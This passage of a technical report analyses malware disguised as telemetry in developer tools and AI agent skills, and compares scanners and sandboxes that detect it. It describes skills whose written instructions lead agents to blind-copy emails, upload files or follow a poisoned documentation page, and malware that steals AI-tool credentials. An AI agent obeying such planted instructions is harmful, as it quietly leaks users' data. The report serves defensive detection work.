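| Promise broken | 495 | 40 | 7.5% |
| Promise kept | 9,405 | 60 | 0.6% |

In this example, a broken promise makes malice more than seven times as likely, while a kept one barely changes the odds. Most of the broken promises still come from honest makers. A mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the cause is often an outdated page or a bug. An undocumented endpoint can be a sign of a malicious skill, but Cursor attributed its own to an incomplete list.

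The right response therefore depends on what the maker got wrong. If claude-mem's filter allows a few totals that its table omits, the developers should correct the table. If a maker promises never to collect prompts and the code attaches them to every event, the reviewer should reject the add-on until the maker has fixed it, whatever the reason for the mismatch. The finding should quote the promise and identify the code that breaks it, so the maker can answer the specific point.

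Even when the maker keeps its promises, the reviewer still has to judge the payload. A maker can accurately disclose that its spreadsheet add-on uploads every file the user opens, and the collection would still be excessive. The switch may also turn off less than its label suggests, as Trae's did.

A publisher may also keep a promise only until the review is over. Li and colleagues describe a skill that researchers at Air Security distributed in June 2026 to test this. The skill's files contained nothing malicious, but its instructions sent the agent to a documentation page the researchers controlled. After the skill had passed review, they added harmful instructions to the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner that examined the skill had cleared it. A reviewer could still have noticed that the skill took instructions from a page its publisher could change at any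 time.

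## How has theft been disguised as telemetry, and what gave it away?

Anyone can label a web path `telemetry` or call a server an analytics service. In three cases from early 2026, code that took private data was labeled this way or ran alongside ordinary analytics. The cases differ in how much a reader could have learned from the files alone.

### The Checkmarx and Bitwarden compromises

On 22 April 2026, attackers published altered versions of KICS and the Bitwarden CLI through official channels. KICS is a free scanner for cloud configuration files from Checkmarx, which sells security-testing software. The Bitwarden CLI is a command-line tool that lets developers and scripts fetch passwords from Bitwarden's password manager. The altered tools sent stolen data to `audit.checkmarx.cx`, which isn't a Checkmarx domain.

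Although the Bitwarden CLI is not agent software, the case is relevant because many agent add-ons also reach users through npm and can run code during installation in the same way. The altered CLI also stole the settings of AI coding tools, which can contain the keys an agent uses.

#### Timeline

Checkmarx (2026) traces the attack to 19 March, when the attackers entered its GitHub repositories after a compromise of Trivy, another security scanner. They published malicious files on 23 March and used cached credentials to publish a second set in April. The table combines Checkmarx's times for 22 April with those from SafeDep's *Bitwarden CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) and Bitwarden (2026).

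| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:31 to 12:59 | Docker Hub, a public registry, offers the altered KICS image |
| 13:06 | Altered Checkmarx extensions for Visual Studio Code appear, and stay up for between five and eight hours |
| 14:17 to 15:41 | GitHub offers an altered Checkmarx "Action", a reusable step for automated builds |
| 21:18 | A suspicious change appears in Bitwarden's publishing script |
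| 21:22 | npm records version 2026.4.0 of `@bitwarden/cli` |
| 21:57 to 23:30 | Bitwarden's stated period of exposure |

Bitwarden gives a period of 93 minutes, and Debian's *CVE-2026-42994* lists the same times, but npm recorded the release 34 minutes before that period began. Bitwarden states that anyone who didn't download the package during the 93 minutes was unaffected, but someone who installed the CLI in the preceding 34 minutes, at 21:40 for example, would do better to check the version number. The Hacker News (2026) reports an estimated 334 downloads.

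It is less clear how the attackers got from Checkmarx to Bitwarden. Socket's *Bitwarden CLI Compromised in Ongoing Checkmarx Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) points to a compromised GitHub Action in Bitwarden's build process. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports instead that Bitwarden's automatic updates pulled in the altered KICS image, but the hours it gives for that image match those Checkmarx lists for the Action. Either way, the attackers published through Bitwarden's own npm channel, so the package had the right name and publisher.

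#### The altered scanner

According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), the altered KICS image still scanned files normally, but it also encrypted the scan results and sent them to the attackers' server. The requests had the User-Agent `KICS-Telemetry/2.0`. The User-Agent field of a web request names the program that sent it, and the programmer can put any text there.

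Although the name is plausible for a scanner, the altered image sent the scan results themselves, which in KICS routinely include credentials and details of internal networks. Usage telemetry might instead report the scanner's version and the number of scans. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Socket's finding that the malware could produce an "uncensored" scan report to send.

The attackers built the image from their own repository, so someone reading Checkmarx's public source code would have found none of this. Docker caught it from evidence about the release. A new image on a repository that Docker monitors triggered a review within about half an hour. Docker then found that Checkmarx had no matching release, that the build record listed a source repository only a day old, and that the timing differed from Checkmarx's normal releases. Docker credits the combination of these facts, each of which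 could have had an innocent cause.

The attackers also reused five existing tags, the names users request images by. A team that had approved `v2.1.20` a week earlier could have received a different program under the same name. Checkmarx stated that the malicious files "did not override previously published, known safe versions", yet its list of malicious tags includes `v2.1.20`. The statement makes sense only if it refers to digests, which are fingerprints calculated from an image's contents. An approval should record the digest, because nobody can reassign it to different contents.

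#### A feature with an impossible date

Attackers added a hidden feature called "MCP addon" to two of Checkmarx's editor extensions. According to Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* (2026), the feature downloaded a roughly 10 MB script from GitHub and ran it when the extension started. The script collected access tokens, keys and the configuration of Claude and other AI tools, then sent them to `audit.checkmarx.cx/v1/telemetry`.

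To make the feature look long established, the attackers gave the change that introduced it a false date in 2022. A reader who knew the field could have caught this, because Anthropic didn't release the Model Context Protocol until 2024.

#### What the Bitwarden package took

In *TeamPCP Campaign Spreads to npm via a Hijacked Bitwarden CLI*, Palas (2026) decoded the list of files that the altered CLI looked for. The list includes SSH keys, npm and Git credentials, cloud credentials, `.env` files (where developers often keep passwords), command history, and the settings of two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Kiro, with their lists of MCP servers. Makari, in *Is Shai-Hulud Back?*, notes that the MCP server lists may contain API keys and database credentials. The package also copied every environment variable and collected secrets from cloud accounts that the machine could reach.

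The Hacker News names AI tools whose settings don't appear in Palas's list, including Cursor, Codex and Aider. A separate feature, which Raj (2026) describes in *The Bitwarden CLI Supply Chain Attack*, may explain part of the difference. The package looked for six AI coding tools, including Codex and Aider, and sent each one it found a prompt asking for the reply "Hello", which no form of error reporting needs to do. If a tool replied, the package added text to the user's shell start-up files. Makari describes that text as a manifesto against AI.

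Bitwarden found no evidence that the attackers had reached the passwords in users' vaults.

#### What was visible before decoding

Raj compared the package with the previous version, 2026.3.0, and found the main program almost unchanged. The attackers had added two files and edited `package.json`, which tells npm how to install and start a package. One edit made npm run a new file, `bw_setup.js`, during installation, and another made the `bw` command start that file instead of the password manager.

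Two further clues were outside the new code. The package was labeled version 2026.4.0, but the program bundled inside it was still labeled 2026.3.0. Users also noticed that Bitwarden's public release history had no version 2026.4.0.

`bw_setup.js` was short and readable. It downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the second new file, `bw1.js`, which held about 10 MB of obfuscated code on a single line. The CLI already ran on Node.js, so it had no obvious need for a second runtime, let alone one that ran obfuscated code during installation.

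A reviewer could have rejected the package on these facts alone, but they don't establish theft. A text search for `checkmarx` or `.ssh` would probably have found nothing, because the attackers had scrambled the server's address and most of the file paths a second time. The word "telemetry" was therefore more useful against people watching the network than against people reading the package, and those watching the network would have seen the URL path only if their tools decrypted the traffic.

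#### What decoding added

The decoded address was suspicious for two reasons. It ended in `.cx`, the domain of Christmas Island, while Checkmarx's website ends in `.com`. It was also in a Bitwarden package. An imitation of Checkmarx's domain might pass unnoticed in a Checkmarx scanner, but users of a password manager have no reason to expect it to report to Checkmarx. The attackers had used the same address in the Checkmarx extensions and didn't change it for Bitwarden.

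The package also encrypted its payload with a new key each time before sending it over HTTPS, and encrypted that key so that only the attackers could recover it. This hid the contents even from the victim's own monitoring tools that could decrypt HTTPS. The encrypted data travelled in a field named `envelope`, which is also Sentry's word for its packages of events, but the match means little because the term is common in cryptography.

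If the server didn't respond, the package searched public messages on GitHub for a replacement address. It could also create a repository in the victim's GitHub account and store the stolen data there. An ordinary error reporter that can't reach its server tries again later or drops the report.

The package encrypted the files it stored on GitHub, but Raj and Makari both found that when a victim belonged to no GitHub organisation, it published the victim's access token in a form that others could decode. A researcher at OX Security warned in The Hacker News that anyone searching GitHub could find and use the stolen credentials, which is true of those tokens but not of the encrypted files.

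The decoded program also quit if the computer's language was Russian. A developer might have a legal reason to turn off telemetry in one country, but it would normally say so, and it would have no reason to stop the whole program.

### MaliciousCorgi

In January 2026, the security company Koi reported on two extensions for Visual Studio Code, which it called the MaliciousCorgi campaign. Both were in Microsoft's official marketplace and worked as AI coding assistants, answering questions about code, explaining errors and suggesting line completions. The Hacker News gives 1,340,869 installs for "ChatGPT - 中文版" and 151,751 for ChatMoss, or about 1.5 million together. The extensions had different publishers but, according to Koi, identical malicious code.

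An assistant of this kind has to send the user's code to a model, so the reviewer has to ask how much code it sends and when.

To complete a line, the extensions sent about 20 lines of code from around the cursor. Other code in the extensions read an entire file when the user opened it and again after every edit. For a 2,000-line file, each read covered 100 times as much code as the completion feature sent. Typing a ten-letter word could send the whole file ten more times.

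Opening a file was enough to send all of it, even if the user hadn't asked the assistant about it. Such a question could have justified sending the file, because the assistant might have needed to see all of it to answer well. Koi also found that the publishers hadn't disclosed the collection or asked for consent.

The code converted each file to Base64, a standard way to write any data as plain text, before sending it. Anyone can reverse Base64, so it shouldn't count as encryption. Developers use it constantly, so finding it in code is very weak evidence of theft.

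#### Collection on the server's command

The extensions could also collect files that the user hadn't opened. Replies from their server could include a field named `jumpUrl`, which sounds like a link, but the extensions treated its contents as a command. One command made them send up to 50 files from the project, of any type except images, without showing the user anything.

Reviewers usually trace data from the user's files to the network. To find this feature, they would have to trace the server's reply to the code that reads files. The field's name wouldn't help, but they could notice that the program passes the field to a function that lists the project's files, which it has no need to do with a link.

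The command does far more than a remote telemetry switch like the one in Cobo's tool. It let the server start a bulk copy of the project's contents, including any passwords in its configuration files. Koi found the command in the code but doesn't report seeing the server send it, so it's unknown how often it was used.

#### The analytics kits

The extension's panel contained a zero-pixel web frame that loaded a page from the publisher. The page, whose title translates as "ChatMoss Data Tracking", ran four commercial analytics kits, from Zhuge.io, GrowingIO, TalkingData and Baidu.

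Legitimate products also use analytics kits, so four of them in an invisible frame would suggest excessive data collection, but not theft of source code. Koi suggests that the operators may have used the resulting profiles to choose whose files to take, but offers no evidence that they did.

The kits matter more to a reviewer as a distraction from the theft. The extension passed the full text of files to the same panel that held the hidden frame. A reviewer who recognised the four analytics companies could have attributed all the panel's traffic to usage tracking and stopped there. Tracing the payload would have distinguished the theft from usage tracking, which doesn't need the text of a file.

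A reviewer with only the package would have seen the frame and its address. Koi had to fetch the page to learn which kits it loaded, and whoever controlled the page could replace them without releasing a new version of the extension.

The extensions copied whole files without disclosing it, which makes this covert exfiltration regardless of what the operators did with the files afterwards. Both extensions were still in the marketplace when Koi and The Hacker News published their reports. Neither report includes a reply about the extensions from their publishers or Microsoft.

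### Flow Nexus

Liu and colleagues identified Flow Nexus, an agent skill for automating workflows, as one of the malicious skills in public registries. They report that it searched the directories that hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials, collected more credentials from environment variables, and then sent them to a fixed address disguised as an "analytics" service.

Most of these steps have an ordinary explanation on their own. A workflow tool may need a cloud key to start a job, and many tools report usage to an analytics service. A hardcoded address isn't suspicious either, since Task Master's DSN is also hardcoded. But an analytics service that counts completed workflows has no use for the user's cloud key, so a trace showing the key in the payload points to theft, whatever the service is called.

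The leak seems unlikely to have been accidental. A bug can put a secret into a report, but usually because the program was already handling that secret when it failed. Flow Nexus had code that looked for credentials in several places, which isn't usually written by accident, and Liu and colleagues mention no error that set off the search.

Outsiders can't easily check this trace because Liu and colleagues describe the skill in one short paragraph and release full samples only to researchers who apply for them. They also link it to a family of skills from three publishers that used the same npm packages and infrastructure. The shared packages are weak evidence of coordination, because unrelated developers often build on the same open-source code. Shared servers would be stronger evidence if the publishers controlled them.

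### Weighing the signals

All the signals in these cases also occur in legitimate software. The table gives an innocent use for each signal and an estimate of how strongly the signal suggests theft. "KICS" here means the altered image.

| Signal | Seen in | Innocent use | Weight alone | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential reads | Bitwarden CLI, Flow Nexus | Logging in to the user's cloud account | Low | Very high if the credentials reach a telemetry payload |
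| Mismatch with purpose | All four | A new feature that the documentation doesn't yet cover | Medium, because excessive collection also fits | High if the code also hides what it sends |
| Unrelated or lookalike domain | KICS, Bitwarden CLI | An outside reporting service, or a maker's second domain | Low if unrelated, high if it imitates another company | Very high if it receives private data |
| Install-time execution | Bitwarden CLI | Compiling a component or fetching the right build | Low | High if it starts unreadable code |
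| Obfuscation | Bitwarden CLI | Protecting commercial code | Low to medium | High if it hides addresses or a list of private files |
| Extra encryption | KICS, Bitwarden CLI | Keeping sensitive reports from companies that relay them | Low | High if the recipient is unexplained |
| Remote commands | MaliciousCorgi | Turning a feature on or off | Low for a switch, high if the server can request files | Very high if users don't know about it |
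| Fallback channels | Bitwarden CLI | A backup server for outages | Low if the maker runs it, high if it uses the victim's account | Very high if the payload holds credentials |

Counting the signals would be a poor way to reach a verdict. A legitimate password manager would score three, because it handles credentials, encrypts them before upload and may run a script at installation to fetch the right build. MaliciousCorgi, which copied its users' source code, would score two, for its mismatch with purpose and its remote commands.

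Warning signs reinforce each other when they involve the same data on the same path. If an install script starts code that reads a cloud key, and that code sends the key to an unexplained host, each step makes an innocent explanation for the others harder to believe. Liu and colleagues also found that credential harvesting and sending data to outside hosts occurred together more often than chance would predict.

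Some signals also overlap. People who want to hide what their code does often both obfuscate it and encrypt the payload, so once a reviewer has found one, finding the other adds less evidence. A lookalike domain and a credential read are more useful together, because they concern separate questions of who receives the data and what data they receive.

A mismatch between behavior and purpose is the only signal present in all four pieces of software. It is also the hardest to automate, because the reviewer has to know what the software is for. A scanner needs to read configuration files and a coding assistant needs to send code, so the reviewer has to check the amount of data, the recipient and the trigger to tell whether either action is a mismatch.

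The absence of a known warning sign is only weak evidence that a package is safe. In July 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-10750* (2026) listed an npm package called `telemetry-metrics`. Its publisher had copied most of the code from a genuine telemetry project and added a file that downloaded a Windows program from an unrelated GitHub account and ran it. The entry describes no data theft by the package itself, but the downloaded program could have done anything the user could do. The program ran when a developer used the library normally, so a reviewer who looked only for install scripts would have missed it.

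## How accurate are static scanners, and what does running the software add?

People found the thefts described so far by looking closely at particular packages. A scanner has to check every package, and nearly all of them are harmless. In one collection of 98,380 agent skills, researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1 in 627. At that rate, if a scanner caught 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged only 2% of the harmless ones, about 93% of the skills it flagged would be harmless.

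### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues, who also identified Flow Nexus, collected these skills from two community registries in January 2026. They scanned every skill with static analysis, ran the ones it flagged, and manually examined those that behaved suspiciously.

| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | |
| Flagged by static analysis | 4,287 | 4.4% |
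| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

The static stage used 14 patterns. Text searches covered the scripts and instructions, and a language model, GPT-5.2, also read the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. One pattern, "external transmission", is meant to catch skills that send sensitive data to outside hosts. The simplified, published version matches calls through Python's `requests` library to any web address except the user's own machine. It does not check what the call sends, so it would match a skill that only reports its version number to its maker.

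The full version of the pattern set is probably narrower than the published patterns suggest. Another published pattern matches any line in which "always" or "must" comes before "run", a common wording in ordinary instructions, but all 14 patterns together flagged only 4.4% of the skills.

Liu and colleagues then tested each flagged skill in a sandbox:

1. They put the skill in a container with planted credentials, which are fake API keys and SSH keys that give access to nothing.
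2. They started the skill through its documented commands and with inputs written by a language model, three to five times each, with a limit of 60 seconds.
3. They recorded its network traffic, its file activity and its requests to the operating system.
4. They passed it to human reviewers if it sent out a planted credential, contacted an undocumented domain, ran hidden code or tried to gain administrator rights.

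A planted key in outgoing traffic shows that the skill read the key and sent it, but it doesn't prove theft. The fake keys had names beginning with `API_`, `TOKEN_` and similar prefixes, so a legitimate weather skill that looks for `API_KEY` would find the planted one and send it to the weather service to log in. An undocumented domain may belong to a crash reporter that the maker forgot to mention.

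For this reason, two researchers independently compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation, and a skill was confirmed as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157 of the 762 skills. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers. The registries later removed all 157.

### What the malicious skills had in common

Liu and colleagues found shadow features, their term for capabilities that nobody could infer from the public description, in 115 of the 157 skills. Undocumented network endpoints made up 47.2% of these features, and obfuscated code only 11.0%. They conclude that comparing documentation with behaviour is the most productive way to find malicious skills.

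That may be right, but they didn't count undocumented endpoints in harmless skills. Their figure shows how often skills that steal data have undocumented endpoints, but a reviewer needs to know how often an undocumented endpoint means theft. Honest makers also leave endpoints out of their documentation, as Cursor did with its incomplete list of hosts.

The researchers also labelled 632 pieces of malicious content in the 157 skills. They found 84.2% of these in `SKILL.md`, the file of written instructions, and only 8.5% in executable code. One publisher, whose 85 skills impersonated well-known brands from a shared template, accounts for 370 of the 632, so the overall figure partly reflects a single campaign. Even if all 370 were in instruction files, at least 62% of other publishers' malicious content was there too, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss most of it.

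### The comparison with Cisco's scanner

Liu and colleagues compared their method, which combines static analysis with a sandbox, to Skill Scanner, a free tool from Cisco. They report a precision (the share of flagged skills that really are malicious) of 99.6% for their method and put Skill Scanner's at no more than 1.1%. Most of the gap is because the two figures come from very different mixtures of skills.

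The 1.1% precision appears to describe the full collection, where only 0.16% of skills were confirmed as malicious. The researchers assumed that Skill Scanner caught all 157 of these skills but don't give the total number it flagged. A precision of 1.1% would require about 14,300 flagged skills. Elsewhere they report that it rated 10.7% of skills critical, or about 10,500, which would give a precision of 1.5%.

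The 99.6% comes from a test on 300 skills, half of them malicious, split into five groups of 60. The method produced an average of 0.6 false alarms per group, or 3 among the 150 harmless skills, a rate of 2%. Even if it caught all 30 malicious skills in each group, its precision would be 30 out of 30.6, or 98%.

The next table applies both false-alarm rates to both mixtures, on the generous assumption that neither method misses anything.

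| Method | False-alarm rate | Precision if half the skills are malicious | Precision if 157 in 98,380 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner, critical ratings | 10.7% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Static analysis and sandbox | 2% | 98% | 7.4% |

On equal terms, the researchers' method is about five times as precise in the full collection, where the published figures suggest ninety times. (The 7.4% leaves out the human reviewers, who removed most of the false alarms in practice.)

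Liu and colleagues also examined why Skill Scanner raised false alarms, and found three causes:

- **It doesn't understand what a function does.** The harmless Python function `re.compile()`, which prepares a text search, triggers a warning about code injection because its name contains "compile".
- **It treats all files alike.** An example command in the documentation looks like an exposed credential, and so does a fake key in a test file.
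- **It mistakes routine operations for attacks.** Clearing a package cache looks like destruction, and a line that merely imports a web-request library counts as network exfiltration.

The last cause applies to telemetry because a program that reports crashes has to load code that can make web requests. A rule like this flags the program before it has sent anything.

### Gaps in the evidence

The 150 harmless skills in the test came from the 94,093 that had triggered no static pattern, so they exclude cases that reviewers find hard, such as a skill that reads a key to log in and also sends usage statistics. The 2% false-alarm rate is therefore little evidence of how well the method handles telemetry. It's also unclear how the method produced any false alarms on these skills, because in the main study a skill without a static flag never reached the sandbox.

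A second result seems more useful to telemetry reviewers than it is. Liu and colleagues based the link between credential harvesting and external transmission on these counts:

| | Sends data out | Doesn't send data out |
|---|---|---|
| **Harvests credentials** | 58 | 43 |
| **Doesn't harvest credentials** | 21 | 35 |

The reported odds ratio of 2.24 means that the odds of sending data out were 2.24 times as high for skills that harvested credentials as for those that didn't. But all 157 skills in the table are malicious, so the ratio can't show whether this combination distinguishes malicious skills from legitimate ones.

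The link could be just as strong among legitimate skills, because a skill that uses an online service normally reads a key and then sends a request. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research agents, reports that this pattern systematically triggers false alarms in three scanner rules. A fourth rule with "exfiltration" in its name found a real problem, which the maintainers fixed, so switching off every such rule would have been a mistake.

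The statistical evidence is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They report a *p*-value of 0.020 and write that it survives correction for multiple tests, but with the 91 pairs of patterns they describe, the corrected threshold would be about 0.0005. Of the 157 skills, 85 came from the publisher with the template, so they aren't independent observations.

The largest puzzle is the 4,130 flagged skills that the researchers did not confirm. They reviewed a sample of 413 and classified 93.2% as dormant malware whose triggers the sandbox hadn't set off, 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks they had missed. If the dormant share held across all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 more malicious skills, and about 93% of the static stage's flags would be correct. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own view that static analysis can't reliably distinguish malice from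 ordinary functions.

The sample also conflicts with the paper's account of the 605 skills that reviewers had rejected. If most of those were harmless tools, at least 303 were, but 4.9% of 4,130 is only about 200. Some of the "dormant" skills may simply contain code that could do harm under conditions nobody observed. The 157 confirmed cases have much better evidence behind them, and the true total could be anywhere from 157 to roughly 4,000.

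### Working out the base rate

The base rate is the share of malicious items in whatever the scanner examines. It affects precision as much as the quality of the scanner does:

precision = malicious skills flagged ÷ (malicious skills flagged + harmless skills flagged)

Take the scanner from the start of this section, with 157 malicious skills in 98,380:

- It flags 95% of the 157 malicious skills, or about 149.
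- It flags 2% of the 98,223 harmless skills, or about 1,964.
- Its precision is 149 ÷ 2,113, or about 7%.

If the dormant skills were malicious, the same scanner would have a precision of about 67%. At the lower base rate, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 660 harmless skills for half its alarms to be correct.

Even at 7% precision, the scanner is useful for deciding which skills to review, because it narrowed 98,380 skills to 2,113 and kept nearly all the malicious ones. It does harm if a team treats a flag as proof of malice, because most of the flagged developers will have done nothing wrong.

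Real scanners do worse than this example. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Skill Scanner in its default form caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With its optional language-model review turned on, it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. The review used a small model, Qwen3:8B, so a stronger one might do better.

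At the base rate in Liu and colleagues' collection, the default version would have a precision of about 0.3%. This is lower than the 1.5% above, partly because Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, not just critical ones. The false-alarm rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from 60 skills presumed harmless, and the researchers hadn't independently checked that all of them were.

Counting alerts doesn't solve the problem. In the same test, one collection of general malware rules triggered an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

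### When scanners disagree

Requiring several scanners to agree may reduce false alarms, but it may also leave very few skills flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. VirusTotal checks files with about seventy antivirus engines, a static analyser looks for dangerous code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the authority it requests. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the total.

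The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged only 14. A team that acted only when the scanners agreed would miss most of the malicious skills, but one that acted on any flag would have to review 53% of the registry.

SkillSpector's "data exfiltration" category appeared on 2.9% of the skills that the registry judged clean and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious, so it barely separates the two groups. "Dangerous code execution" was about seven times as common among suspicious skills. Koc and colleagues describe "data exfiltration" as slightly more common among clean skills, which is true of the raw counts (1,196 clean and 996 suspicious) but not of the rates, because there were many more clean skills.

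Koc and colleagues explain that skills are often meant to send data out. An email summariser, for example, delivers its summary to a channel the user chose. The registry's verdicts also came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they aren't an independent check on the scanners.

*Context Matters* (2026) reports that how safe the skill ecosystem appears depends strongly on which scanner is used, and argues for reading each skill together with the repository it comes from. According to a survey cited in *Scientific Agent Skills*, reading them together removes the great majority of suspicions. A repository can show why a skill calls an outside host, and reading it takes much less work than building a sandbox.

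### What static analysis catches and misses

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, set out to measure which attacks static analysis can find. Their tool gives each skill a score from 0 to 100, based on five checks:

- dangerous words and code patterns
- unusual statistical properties, such as those of encrypted text
- data flows from a sensitive source to a network sink
- unusual combinations of libraries
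- differences between what the skill declares and what its code does

The data-flow check, a form of taint analysis, matters most. The researchers tested the tool on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious skills they made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills.

| Type of attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 93% |
| Prompt injection (text that manipulates the agent) | 12 | 42% |
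| Downloading and running a remote script | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying files on the user's machine | 11 | 0% |

The result for exfiltration is encouraging, because a tool can trace a credential through code that reads it, encodes it and posts it. But the test didn't measure whether the tool could tell such code from telemetry, and invented attacks may be easier to find than real ones. Across all attack types, the tool caught 62% of malicious skills with a precision of 63%, which implies it flagged nearly 5% of the harmless ones. At the base rate above, its precision would be about 2%.

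Chen and colleagues also ran the tool on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills. It flagged 1.75% of them, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools.

Their answer is to use language models in tiers. Static analysis scores every skill, at a rate of more than 100 a second. A language model, which processes about one skill a second, reads only the 2% or so that static analysis can't classify with confidence. Skills that score above about 45 are blocked automatically, and a sandbox contains whatever gets through. This costs about a fiftieth as much as having the model read everything.

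The drawback of this saving is that a skill with a low static score never reaches the model. None of the file-destroying skills scored high enough to be flagged, so they might never reach even a better model in the second tier. Automatically blocking the highest-scoring skills is also hard to justify. Those skills most need a second reading, because in the real collection they were mostly legitimate tools.

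A static tool can also return a clean result because it never analysed the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested its own scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The scanner's static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could analyse only Python code and JSON descriptions. All seven received a risk score of zero, which a reviewer could mistake for "safe".

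When Huang and colleagues ran the servers in a sandbox, the scanner flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from malicious tools to outdated packages. The test included no harmless server for comparison, so the score may partly reflect what any JavaScript server does when it starts.

### Theft by written instruction

Mitiga's testing skill needed only written instructions to make an agent publish a project. Liu and colleagues found an email skill whose instructions told the agent to blind-copy every message to an outside address without asking or telling the user. The skill needed no script because the agent used its normal email tool. A data-flow tool therefore has nothing to trace, but a person reading the instructions can see the problem at once. Usage reporting doesn't require the text of anyone's email, and an honest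 developer has no reason to tell the agent to keep the copying secret.

Other instructions look more ordinary. The same researchers found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer who knew about the original could have found the change in seconds by comparing the two.

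Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* (2026) describes instruction files that tell a coding agent to capture the developer's prompts and send them to an outside endpoint. Mitiga's *PromptLogger* covers six cases from public repositories, in which the files also recorded data such as access tokens and environment variables. Task Master's telemetry included prompts too, but its release note disclosed this, while Mitiga describes these files as recording quietly.

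Mitiga, which sells security products, doesn't give a rate for such files. It scanned more than 50,000 files, but these included malicious samples it had generated itself, so the total can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Mitiga advises users to treat each flag from its scanner as a reason for review, not as a finding of malware.

Datadog Security Labs points out that the text of a Claude Code skill can include shell commands, marked with an exclamation mark, that run before the model receives the text. The model therefore can't stop them from running. A reviewer should read these commands as carefully as a script, and an organisation can turn the feature off with the setting `disableSkillShellExecution`.

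#### A detector based on attention

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) tried to find malicious instructions without having a large model read every word. They used attention, the weight a language model gives to each part of its input. A harmful instruction works only if the agent attends to it, so they ran the whole skill through a small model and measured which passages drew the most attention. A larger model then judged only the top five.

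They scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. The two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and sorted them as follows:

| Reviewers' judgement | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use security tools | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The published precision of 83% counts only the 131 malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. The malicious skills make up 36% of all 359, or 70% if every disputed one was malicious too. Two people with security experience read the skills in full and still couldn't agree on a third of them.

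One of the malicious skills offered stock analysis. A setting in it sent every request through a proxy whose address and password were written into the skill. The requests still went to the expected market-data services, but whoever ran the proxy could watch them and change the replies. The skill read no private files and ran no shell commands. Etteib and colleagues note that the attack fits in a single configuration line, which makes it very hard to find by analysing code.

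A list of approved destinations wouldn't necessarily help either, because the final destination is genuine. The reviewer has to notice the proxy and ask why a stock tool needs one. Mitiga found settings with a similar effect, which replaced the address for Claude's model requests with a third party's. Companies sometimes change this address to route requests through their own gateway, so the reviewer again has to find out who runs the host.

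Etteib and colleagues' detector caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 10. But Skill Scanner had caught 73 of 80 in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their samples. Etteib and colleagues drew theirs from skills that their own methods had flagged, which favours their detector. The version they deployed caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills in their laboratory test. The detector also doesn't cover scripts outside the instruction file.

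### What running the software adds

Reading the code shows what a program could send, but running it can also show the data it actually sent, including values that depend on a library's defaults, an environment variable or a server's reply. If an add-on builds its reporting address from several pieces, the sandbox records the finished address. To check whether an error message contains a password, a tester can put a fake password in the configuration file, cause the error and look for the password in the report.

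That last step matters because crash reporters may send nothing until something fails, so a tester learns little about them from a run without failures. The tester has to make the program fail in several ways, preferably while it is handling planted secrets. The tester can also run it again with telemetry turned off to check whether the setting works, as segfault22 did with Trae.

The tester also needs to decrypt the traffic, because a recording of an encrypted Sentry report shows the host but not the project ID or the event. Decrypting the traffic may still not reveal the payload if the software encrypts it separately, as the altered Bitwarden CLI does.

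Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much this kind of evidence helps. They gave the same language-model system different information about the same 140 skills:

| Information given to the system | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | Precision at 157 in 98,380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.3% |
| With static findings | 28 | 3 | 1.1% |
| With sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 1.5% |
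| With both | 68 | 5 | 1.6% |

Sandbox evidence helped most. With it, the system caught more thefts and other attacks and raised three-quarters fewer false alarms. With static findings alone, the system flagged too few skills and missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. The last column applies the base rate from Liu and colleagues' collection. At that rate, even the best version would produce about sixty false alarms for every malicious skill it caught.

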